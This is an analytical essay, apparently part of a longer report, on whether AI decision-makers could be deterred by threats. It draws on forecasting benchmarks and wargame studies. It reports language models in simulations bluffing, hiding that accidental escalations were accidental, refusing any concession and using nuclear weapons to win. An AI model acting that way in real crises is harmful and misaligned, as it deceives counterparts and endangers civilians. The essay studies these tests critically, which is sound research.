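Suppose a government makes 100 threats that look identical from outside and would carry out 15 of them. An AI that knows this record but can't tell the threats apart gives each one a 15% chance of being carried out and holds back every time. Its estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events it calls 15% likely happen 15% of the time, but the 85 bluffs still deter it because 15 of the threats are real.

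Now suppose better intelligence lets the AI sort the threats into 20 that look serious, of which 12 are real, and 80 that look doubtful, of which 3 are real. It puts the chance of punishment at 60% for the serious group and about 4% for the doubtful group. These estimates are as well calibrated as before, but the AI now attacks 80 times and is punished 3 times. If it could pick out every bluff, it would hold back only 15 times.

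This ability to tell cases apart, which forecasters call "resolution", can also help deterrence. If the government would carry out only 5 of its 100 threats, an AI that couldn't tell them apart would give each a 5% chance of being carried out and attack every time. An AI with perfect resolution would hold back from the 5 real ones. Better resolution strengthens real threats when bluffs are so common that no threat would otherwise be believed, but it mainly exposes bluffs when real threats are common enough to make the bluffs believable.

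The threatening side can use AI too. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's view that AI may make military deception more effective, acting as a "fog of war machine". If he is right, a target's AI might be little better at telling bluffs from real threats, and bluffs would keep working. If he is wrong, a government facing such an AI would have good reason to threaten only what it was prepared to do. However, an opponent that learned the AI's threshold might also find ways to exploit it.

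### Vague threats and dread

Some threats are meant to leave the target unsure what would happen. In January 1991, shortly before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or supported terrorism against the coalition. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, although Bush had already decided not to.

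Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, but it did set the oil fields on fire. Scholars still disagree about whether the hint of nuclear retaliation explains Iraq's restraint. An AI that had worked out Bush's real intentions would have ignored the hint and considered only the conventional forces massing on the border. Otherwise, it would have needed to estimate the probability of nuclear retaliation, and a low estimate might not have changed its choice.

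Dread can give an unlikely danger more influence than its probability warrants. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to overweight small probabilities. In the formula they fitted to the results, a 5% chance of a loss is weighted as if it were about 11%. In the worked example, attacking has an expected value of 5 when the chance of punishment is 5%. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights on both the gain and the loss, its value falls to about −2, so a leader who weighed the odds that way would not attack.

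The participants were graduate students choosing between hypothetical gambles, so the exact figures may not apply to a president. Later experiments found that people who learn the odds from experience, rather than being told them, often underweight rare events, so a leader who has defied several warnings unharmed may feel very little dread.

An AI that treated risks as arithmetic, as many of the models tested by Mikaelson and colleagues did, would not add this extra margin of caution. A commentary from the Irregular Warfare Center similarly argues, based on how language models behaved in simulated crises, that they have absorbed the logic of deterrence from human writing but not the visceral human reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

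But an AI that calculates calmly won't always dismiss a remote danger, because the size of the punishment is uncertain too. Suppose an AI thinks punishment would probably mean a loss of 90, but sees a 10% chance that it would grow into a nuclear war with a loss of 10,000. The average loss is then 1,081, and the probability of punishment needed to deter the AI falls from 10% to 0.9%. A threat that is only 5% likely to be carried out is now more than enough. An AI that ignored the nuclear war because it was unlikely would be calculating badly. So a vague threat can still deter a calculating AI, provided that the AI includes the worst outcome in its estimates and has goals that make that outcome a disaster.

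### How accurate are AI forecasts?

All of this assumes that an AI would estimate the chance of punishment well. The best evidence that it might comes from forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. The leading system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

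The claim has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024, a limitation the institute acknowledges. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that forecasters answering ForecastBench's market questions are shown the current prediction-market price. By August, none of the 527 human and AI forecasters in the comparison had reliably beaten that price. An AI planning a surprise attack would have no market price for the enemy's response, because nobody could bet on the response to an attack they didn't know was coming.

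A separate tournament in spring 2026 also ended in a near tie. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of the best AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. They had lost by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the 2026 tournament. These are demanding comparisons because few heads of government forecast as well as professionals.

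AI systems forecast worse without outside information, which they might lose if an attack cut their communications. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested models without web access on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Scores were the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On questions about recent events, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while giving every question the same average probability would have scored about 0.216. Newer versions did no better. On the 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, much worse than the older Opus 4.1, which scored 0.102.

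Errors near the threshold matter most for deterrence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested models on 300 questions, also without web access. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 36 events less than a 10% chance, averaging about 5%, but 7 of them (19%) happened. In the worked example, an AI that underestimated the chance of punishment this badly would attack expecting to gain 5 on average, but would lose about 9 on average. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, and newer models may do better.

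Models can also be too cautious. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) found that teams favoured by four AI agents won more often than the agents predicted. The agents mostly picked the same teams but bet different amounts, so their returns ranged from an 18% loss to a 10% gain. Two AI decision-makers could likewise agree about a threat but respond to it differently.

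Threats of denial depend on another estimate, the AI's chance of succeeding if it acts. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that a leading model gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine. It was better at ranking the problems, since it tended to solve the ones it had rated most likely. Mathematics is very different from war, but an AI this overconfident about an invasion would be hard to deter with minefields and air defences.

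AI models can also forecast badly when a trend suddenly breaks. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast quantities that can grow faster and faster before collapsing, such as epidemics, house prices and territory in a strategy game. More capable models made better short-range forecasts but worse long-range ones, because they extended the growth more aggressively. Scoring the models on yes-or-no questions hid this problem. Telling them what the numbers represented fixed the problem for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could halt the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

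An army's advance can follow the same pattern, gaining speed until the enemy retaliates in force. If the finding carries over to war, an AI might mention the danger of retaliation in its analysis and still plan as though the advance would continue.

### Reading threats before the 2026 Iran war

The closest test of how models read threats in a real crisis used the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked several models about the conflict at 11 points in time, giving them only news published before each one.

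On 27 February, when the researchers asked about American strikes, all the models answered that they were imminent. The researchers also asked whether the United States might prefer sanctions or diplomacy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still answered that such a large build-up had made it very hard for Washington to back down, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash now leaned towards diplomacy and described the build-up as leverage in the Geneva talks. The United States struck the next day. If an AI's reading of its opponent shifted in this way, whether it was deterred might depend on which question its operators asked.

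After the strikes, Iranian officials threatened severe retaliation without limits. The models mostly discounted this language and expected Iran to aim at military targets, because indiscriminate bombing would invite an overwhelming American response. The exact calculator would treat a vague threat the same way. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini had also partly discounted a real threat the day before, so scepticism about threats doesn't guarantee accuracy. The models were also commenting on a crisis between other countries, which may be easier than forecasting an opponent's moves in a crisis of their own, as Payne's models had to do.

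### Nuclear risks without a record

AI estimates can be accurate when there is plenty of comparable data. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), researchers asked models to estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and gave them the results of similar agents. The average calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on the test.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war, and Horowitz points out that developers would have to train early-warning algorithms on simulated attacks. A simulation contains its designers' assumptions about how leaders would respond, so an AI trained on it could make very precise predictions based on those assumptions that misjudge real leaders.

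Suppose there have been 20 comparable crises, and none ended in nuclear use. By the usual statistical standard, this is consistent with any risk from zero to about 14% per crisis. A common rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. An AI that uses this estimate and is deterred only by a risk above 10% would attack, although the evidence doesn't rule out a risk of about 14%.

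A human leader in the same position might refuse to gamble because the risk is unknown. Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, even when the unknown odds could just as easily be better. A calculator that only maximises expected value has no such preference, because it uses its average estimate however uncertain that estimate is.

A government could still build this caution into its AI by telling it to assume the highest risk the evidence allows. In this example, the AI would then use 14% and hold back. Nuclear threats whose risk nobody can measure would regain their power to deter, but so would many bluffs. A government that wanted its AI to stand firm would have a reason to leave the instruction out.

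## How have language models responded to threats in simulated crises?

Nobody knows how an AI would respond to a threat in a real war, so researchers test language models in wargames, where players make decisions for governments or armed forces in a fictional conflict. In the best known, Kenneth Payne's tournament of February 2026, three models threatened each other with nuclear weapons over hundreds of turns. The threats seldom made an opponent back down, and no model ever offered a concession. The implications for deterrability depend a good deal on how the game worked.

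### Wargames before 2026

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, was an early attempt to study deterrence between machines. In its wargame, which used no AI, human experts commanded weapons that could act on their own in a future confrontation in Asia between China and the United States and its allies. Some players switched their weapons to autonomous operation to show resolve, and the speed of the machines contributed to unplanned escalation. The game produced the tentative finding, cited by Johnson, that machines would read signals less reliably than people. But humans made every decision, so the game is better evidence about how people behave around autonomous weapons than about how an AI would read a threat.

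*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries, and another model described the results of their actions. The countries could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons.

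All five models escalated, sometimes in sudden, hard-to-predict ways. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The models tended to get into arms races, and some justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantages of striking first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 later models.

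These experiments counted how often models escalated but did not vary the threats the models faced, so they are evidence about peacefulness more than deterrability. Using a model as referee adds another uncertainty. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that the referee can itself cause escalation, because the players respond to events as it describes them.

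*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with humans, which most of this research does not do. The researchers ran a fictional crisis between the United States and China with 214 national security experts, and had language models simulate teams of players in the same crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models differed on individual actions and were more aggressive in some versions. Payne summarises the study as finding that models were "significantly more aggressive", but the researchers wrote only that they "can be".

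Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' choices. A model whose choices don't change with such extreme descriptions is a poor stand-in for a particular human leader, however aggressive it is on average.

### How Payne's tournament worked

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had 347 warheads but a far larger army. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

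In each turn, the model first assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent, and then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and chose the action it would actually take. The two could differ, so a model could bluff, and its opponent could look back over recent turns to see how often it had done so.

Both sides moved at the same time, so a model could respond to a new threat only on the following turn, when it again had to guess the opponent's move.

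The models chose from an escalation ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. Another returned all forces to their positions before the crisis. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures, and ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne assigned each action a number between −95 and 1,000 for scoring, but gave the models only verbal descriptions.

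The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A five-point lead won the game outright. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end of the final turn won. Payne uses territory to represent any strategic advantage that one side can gain only at the other's expense.

He also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the model that had the accident learned that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an action had been accidental, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. The opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression.

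### How opponents responded to nuclear threats

Payne measured responses by checking whether the opponent de-escalated on the following turn. He gives several figures, which cover different sets of actions:

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear action, including signals and threats | 268 | 25% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher, in the main text | Not given | 18% |
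| Tactical nuclear use or higher, counted by model | 28 | 14% |
| An explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threat | 285 | 27% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against forces on or near a battlefield. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's own summary of the study, gives the 25% figure as the response to tactical use, but in the full study it covers every nuclear action, including announcements. The two tactical figures also differ, and Payne doesn't explain why. With only 28 cases, a result of 14% is consistent with a true rate between about 6% and 31%, so the differences between these figures matter less than the fact that all of them are low.

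The models were even less willing to back down. None chose any of the eight concessions. Their most accommodating action was to return their forces to the starting line, which they chose 45 times (6.9% of all choices). When a model de-escalated further up the ladder, it switched to a less extreme attack or threat and kept competing for the territory.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred, but his figures mostly measure compellence, because they record whether a model reduced something it was already doing. A threat counts as a failure if the opponent kept fighting at the same level, even if the threat had stopped it from escalating. Nor are the figures fairly comparable with Sechser's 41% success rate for human compellent threats, because he counted how whole disputes ended, and a model that ignored a threat on one turn could still give way five turns later.

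Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves, so we can't tell whether the nuclear threats changed the models' behaviour at all. If that rate were 10%, a rate of 25% after nuclear moves would suggest that nuclear pressure made opponents more cautious. If it were 40%, the same 25% would suggest that nuclear pressure provoked them.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to carry them out, so the overall success rate mostly shows how models responded to an opponent with a record of empty threats. Claude followed through more often, but its opponents de-escalated after only 29% of its 34 conditional threats, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2. Claude's better record of carrying out threats made almost no difference to how opponents responded, at least over a single turn.

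The counts of responses exclude strikes that ended a game at once, because no turn followed them. Payne observes that the few successes among the remaining strikes came from players who had already shown that they would act. This is some evidence that the models paid attention to credibility, but four successes among 28 tactical strikes are too few to establish a pattern.

### How rivals exploited GPT-5.2's restraint

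The games without a deadline offer better evidence that the models adjusted to what they expected an opponent to do. GPT-5.2 usually avoided escalating in them and lost all four it played against the other models. Claude won all six of its games.

GPT-5.2's opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" more often than they did Claude's or Gemini's, but they expected it to remain restrained. Although it had the stronger nuclear arsenal in these games, with 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power, its opponents expected it not to use that arsenal and escalated further than it would.

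In one game, GPT-5.2 warned of "appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons, but its only action that turn was to announce that it was considering using nuclear weapons itself. On the same turn, Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon and wrote that the moment had come to break GPT-5.2's resolve, and it later won the game.

Claude's pattern was more effective. At the lower levels of the ladder, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once it reached the nuclear levels, it usually did more than it had announced. Claude also forecast most accurately of the three, with an average error of 85 points on the ladder and almost no tendency to guess too high or too low.

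Claude correctly judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to punish an attack, and it attacked and succeeded, as one would expect of the exact calculator described earlier. Such a player still takes threats into account, and might hold back from an opponent it expected to retaliate. The tournament can't confirm that Claude would do so, because the models that did retaliate also differed from GPT-5.2 in many other ways.

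### What changed under a deadline

GPT-5.2's results reversed in games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. It won six of eight, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-5.2's median peak level rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (well into the range of threats against cities). It crossed the tactical threshold in all eight deadline games, but in only one of its six open-ended games, counting the game against itself.

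With so few games, the reversal in wins could be partly luck. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time. The change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated is much harder to attribute to chance.

GPT-5.2's rivals did not predict its change in behavior. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points and was close to an outright win. It interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy major cities and won the game. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty warnings might conceal preparations for a real strike, but predicted another threat instead. Both models underestimated the danger despite evidence of it, because they relied on GPT-5.2's past behavior.

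Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training, in which human raters may have preferred answers that avoided violence. He describes the result as a high threshold for escalation that urgent circumstances can overcome, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. Under pressure, GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint, describing its strikes as limited to military targets and never choosing all-out nuclear war. It reached that level in two games because accidents pushed its choices higher.

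The simple model suggests another explanation. A player who holds back in a game without a deadline can hope to recover later, but a player who is behind at a deadline and holds back is certain to lose. With a gain of 10 and a punishment of 90, the deterrence threshold is 10% if the player loses nothing by holding back, but 70% if holding back means losing 60. Even a decision-maker that weighed threats perfectly could therefore be cautious without a deadline and reckless when facing one.

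The end of the game also limits punishment, because an opponent cannot retaliate after the last turn. GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the last turn of one 15-turn game. It had written that the strike could invite retaliation, but that there was "no future turn to recover" the territory. A real government that launched a nuclear strike just before a deadline could still face retaliation after it.

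Payne also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the crises themselves. The open-ended games were about allies' loyalty or a rising power. The deadline games included one in which players read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and another in which defeat meant the overthrow of their government. Higher stakes alone could have made GPT-5.2 bolder. But Payne reports that in earlier rounds, when the software did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in the crisis with the first-strike warning, which suggests the deadline itself mattered.

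*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested the effect of a known ending more directly. Its models played a repeated security dilemma, in which two sides that prefer peace may still attack out of fear of each other. When the game's length was unknown, some models argued for striking first as a precaution, while others tried to keep cooperating. Every observed game with a known length ended in conflict. Standard game theory predicts this because neither side has a reason to cooperate on the last turn, so neither can credibly promise to reward cooperation on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

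### Two players who believed each other

When Claude played itself, both players rated each other's credibility highly, yet one won outright after only seven turns. Payne calls this a "credibility trap" and argues that believing the other side's threats gave both players the confidence to escalate, though one might expect such belief to make a crisis more stable.

But GPT-5.2's game against itself involved equally credible players, and in the full 40 turns neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Games in which both sides were highly credible therefore included both the fastest kind of escalation and almost none. The crises also differed. Claude's was a struggle between a rising and a declining power, in which the rising side was told that its opportunity might not come again, while GPT-5.2's was a test of alliance leadership.

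Threats may have failed to deter because the players lacked assurance that their restraint would not be exploited. One Claude player wrote that if it backed down, rivals worldwide would learn that pressure worked. If each player expected the other to take advantage of restraint, neither had a reason to stop even if it believed the other's threats. GPT-5.2 and its copy, by contrast, each had good reason to expect restraint in return.

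### What the 95% figure means

News coverage of the tournament often cited a figure of 95%, but the paper reports that figure for two different results. In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting weapons on alert or announcing that they might use them. The share of games in which at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use was also 95%.

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a King's College London press release, describes this signalling as "threatening nuclear strikes". It says tactical nuclear use was less common, but also quotes Payne's statement that tactical use occurred in 95% of games. Each model used tactical weapons in a smaller share of games: 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) overstates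 tactical use by reporting that all the models deployed tactical weapons repeatedly in nearly all the simulations.

The paper's own figure for nuclear use counts any action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and two of the actions above that level are threats against cities. Claude reached exactly the lower of these threats in 10 of its 14 games, so some games counted as nuclear use might contain only a threat. The count also includes actions that the accident rule had raised.

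*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises that rule because it could only make an action more extreme. In two of the three games that reached all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and the software replaced it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The post adds that the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical threshold in at most 11% of its turns. A single such action is enough for a game to count towards the 95%.

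The tournament had no human players, so none of these figures compares AI with people. The newsletter Import AI (2026) nevertheless reported that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios".

### What the rules and roles encouraged

A player who chose the less extreme action lost territory, and territory decided who won, so conceding almost always brought defeat closer. The models' refusal to concede would be more surprising if conceding could have saved something, as when a real government gives up a province to protect its capital.

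The rules also left out most of the harm nuclear war does. Nuclear strikes destroyed conventional and nuclear forces, and the game ended if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, but civilian deaths did not lower either side's score. In terms of the simple model, the prompts described a large C, the loss from punishment, but the scoring gave it very little weight, so a language model playing mainly to win had little reason to be deterred.

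Another rule rewarded the first nuclear strike. Until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, the simulation scored a threat to destroy cities as a much lower level of escalation. After that, the threat counted in full and could win a large amount of territory. Payne intended the rule to stop players from making empty threats against cities, but it also made a limited strike useful preparation for a larger threat. The rule helps explain who won, but it explains the models' choices only if they worked out the scoring from the changes in territory they saw each turn.

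The assigned roles also encouraged forceful behavior. State Beta's leader was described as unpredictable, fond of dramatic gestures and willing to take risks, while State Alpha's was more cautious but acutely aware of the need to project strength. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, according to Payne, who compares this to Richard Nixon's idea that a leader should sometimes appear mad. At least some of Gemini's remarks repeat the description of the leader it was playing.

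Payne replies that all three models played both leaders and kept their distinctive styles. Given the same prompts, GPT-5.2 held back where Claude escalated, so the prompts alone do not explain the differences between the models. But they may still explain what the models had in common, including their refusal to make any concession, because all three had read that backing down would invite further challenges.

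Whether AI players use nuclear weapons might depend heavily on the goal they are given. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

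They ran each version only a few times, and their players described their moves freely, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference made the games calmer. Their result still fits the simple model well. Telling a player to win the dispute makes acting more valuable to it and holding back worse, and both changes make a threat less effective. If the goal is what drives escalation, the officials who write an AI's instructions have more influence over its deterrability than the company that trained it.

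League and Dawson propose testing this with a few hundred runs of one model in one crisis, varying whether the game sets the goal and whether the players choose actions from a menu. Payne acknowledges that his 21 games are too few to answer such questions, and all three developers whose models he used have since released newer ones.

### Why the nuclear taboo looked weak

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Many scholars attribute this partly to a taboo, a shared sense that using one would be wrong even where it might be militarily useful. Payne found little sign of such a taboo in the models. They treated a tactical nuclear strike as another step in the contest, and the only firm limit they recognised was between limited nuclear use and the destruction of cities.

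Payne offers two explanations. One is that the models lack the fear that, in his view, influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The other is that the nuclear taboo may persist in people partly because of images of Hiroshima, and a model might not learn a prohibition that depends on feeling.

His other explanation is that the human taboo may be weaker than it seems. The record covers only about 80 years and contains no nuclear use in a crisis between great powers. Leaders may have been lucky, or may never have faced enough pressure to break the taboo. If so, the models may have behaved much as people would in the same position.

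GPT-5.2's behaviour counts somewhat against the first explanation. It held back in most of its open-ended games and tried to spare civilians in the others, yet it never expressed horror at nuclear war, so something other than fear was restraining it. The second explanation is harder to test. Humans would have to play the same game to show whether they would use nuclear weapons as readily, and even they would know that nobody was going to die.

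*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that the models learned their attitude from strategists' writing. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private meetings that aren't in the training data. A model that took the public statements literally would treat nuclear use as more normal than the officials who wrote them do.

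If this explanation is right, a government that advertises its resolve to deter enemies would also be teaching future AI systems that resolute states use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that their account is plausible but unproven, and they encourage strategists to write more about restraint. They also insist that games between AI players reveal something about AI models but very little about how humans would fight a nuclear war.

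### Tests on newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with graduate students who had taken part in simulations for their courses. The simulations were about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions.

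In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This may be partly because the wildfire simulation, which produced the most agreement, had only one round. Both the models and the students tended to choose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was especially large for Gemini, Claude and Mistral, while GPT-5.2 stayed fairly stable, as it had in Payne's games without a deadline.

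The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, even as those choices became more severe. Judging an AI's willingness to escalate by the tone of its reasoning could therefore be badly misleading. However, the students were not national leaders, and the simulations did not test how the students or the models responded to a particular threat.

Payne ran all his simulations in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points this out and asks whether a language's cultural associations in the training data could make a model more restrained. If so, the same threat might affect an AI differently depending on the language of its instructions.

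Another test was small and informal but changed only one fact at a time. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that an enemy was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians. The models could stop the attack only by destroying a missile battery in a crowded district, which would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Grok, Mistral, GPT and Kimi struck most of the time, whoever the enemy was.

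Whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck depended heavily on the enemy's nationality. It struck in none of 32 runs when the civilians were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. When Sonnet played the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but when it played China, it never struck the United States. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it more weakly.

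A model like Sonnet 5.5 could be easy for one country to deter and hard for another, even if both made the same threat. Fitoussi's scenario doesn't establish this, because Claude was deciding whether to stop an attack already under way, and he did not vary how the enemy would respond. A researcher could use the same method to test deterrability directly by fixing the nationality and raising the chance of retaliation from 5% to 15% to 50%.

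## How predictable are AI decisions in practice?

In Fitoussi's results, the enemy's nationality changed what Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. This gives some reason to doubt that a machine would decide consistently, which is assumed both by people who expect it to ignore threats and by people who expect it to respond to them reliably.

"Predictable" can mean at least three things. A system might give the same answer every time it gets the same question. It might give different answers in steady proportions, as a die does. Or it might follow a rule that still holds when the situation changes, such as attacking whenever punishment seems less than 10% likely. A system can be predictable in one of these senses but not another. For example, a model that always holds back when its briefing calls the enemy "hostile" and always attacks when the briefing says "aggressive" answers each briefing consistently,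 but it has no rule that an adversary could use.

### Asking the same question five times

The largest test of repeatability is the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, by Jensen and colleagues. Two experts in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country was deciding and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 questions. They asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

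In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, and using them. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often.

| Model | Chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use | All five answers identical | Answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear options |
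|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 25% | 42% |

Across all the models, the five answers were identical for only 43% of escalation questions. For 11% of questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option at least once and no escalation at least once.

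All five answers matched on 43% of questions, which sounds less consistent than it is. If a model gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question, all five would match on about 44% of questions. But at least four would match on about 84%, and in fact at least four matched on only 67%. The models must have given nearly the same answer every time on some questions and varied widely on others. An adversary can't tell from an average which kind of question its own crisis resembles.

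Consistency also doesn't imply restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model in a crisis and also recommended nuclear use most often. DeepSeek was the least consistent. 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions where it also gave a non-nuclear answer, so asking it only once could easily have been misleading.

A fixed menu may also exaggerate or hide differences between answers. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let five older models write their own advice to an American president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and scored each pair from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). Swapping words for synonyms scored 0.08 on average, and changing a text's meaning scored 0.37. They treated 0.25 as the point where meaning starts to differ, and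 all five models scored above it.

One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 for inconsistency. The first recommended holding talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million to speed up automated defences for the fleet, and permission to use non-lethal force. An admiral would care about the difference, but an adversary could reasonably read both as restraint, so the score probably overstates the kind of inconsistency that matters for deterrence.

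### Changing the country, the framing or the language

In the benchmark, changing the country the model advised had a larger effect than adding sentences about danger. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. GLM's rate ranged from 55% for North Korea to 10% for Israel, while Claude's stayed between 7% and 16% for every country.

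Some of this may be accurate. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use, and in a follow-up check a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. But a government that watched a model advise the United States would learn little about how the same model would advise North Korea.

The added sentences said that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was an option. They raised the nuclear-option rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. Framing mattered more in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, found that all eight models they tested escalated more when the scenario stressed possible American coercion. Prompts that emphasised international law and Greenland's right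 to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its original level.

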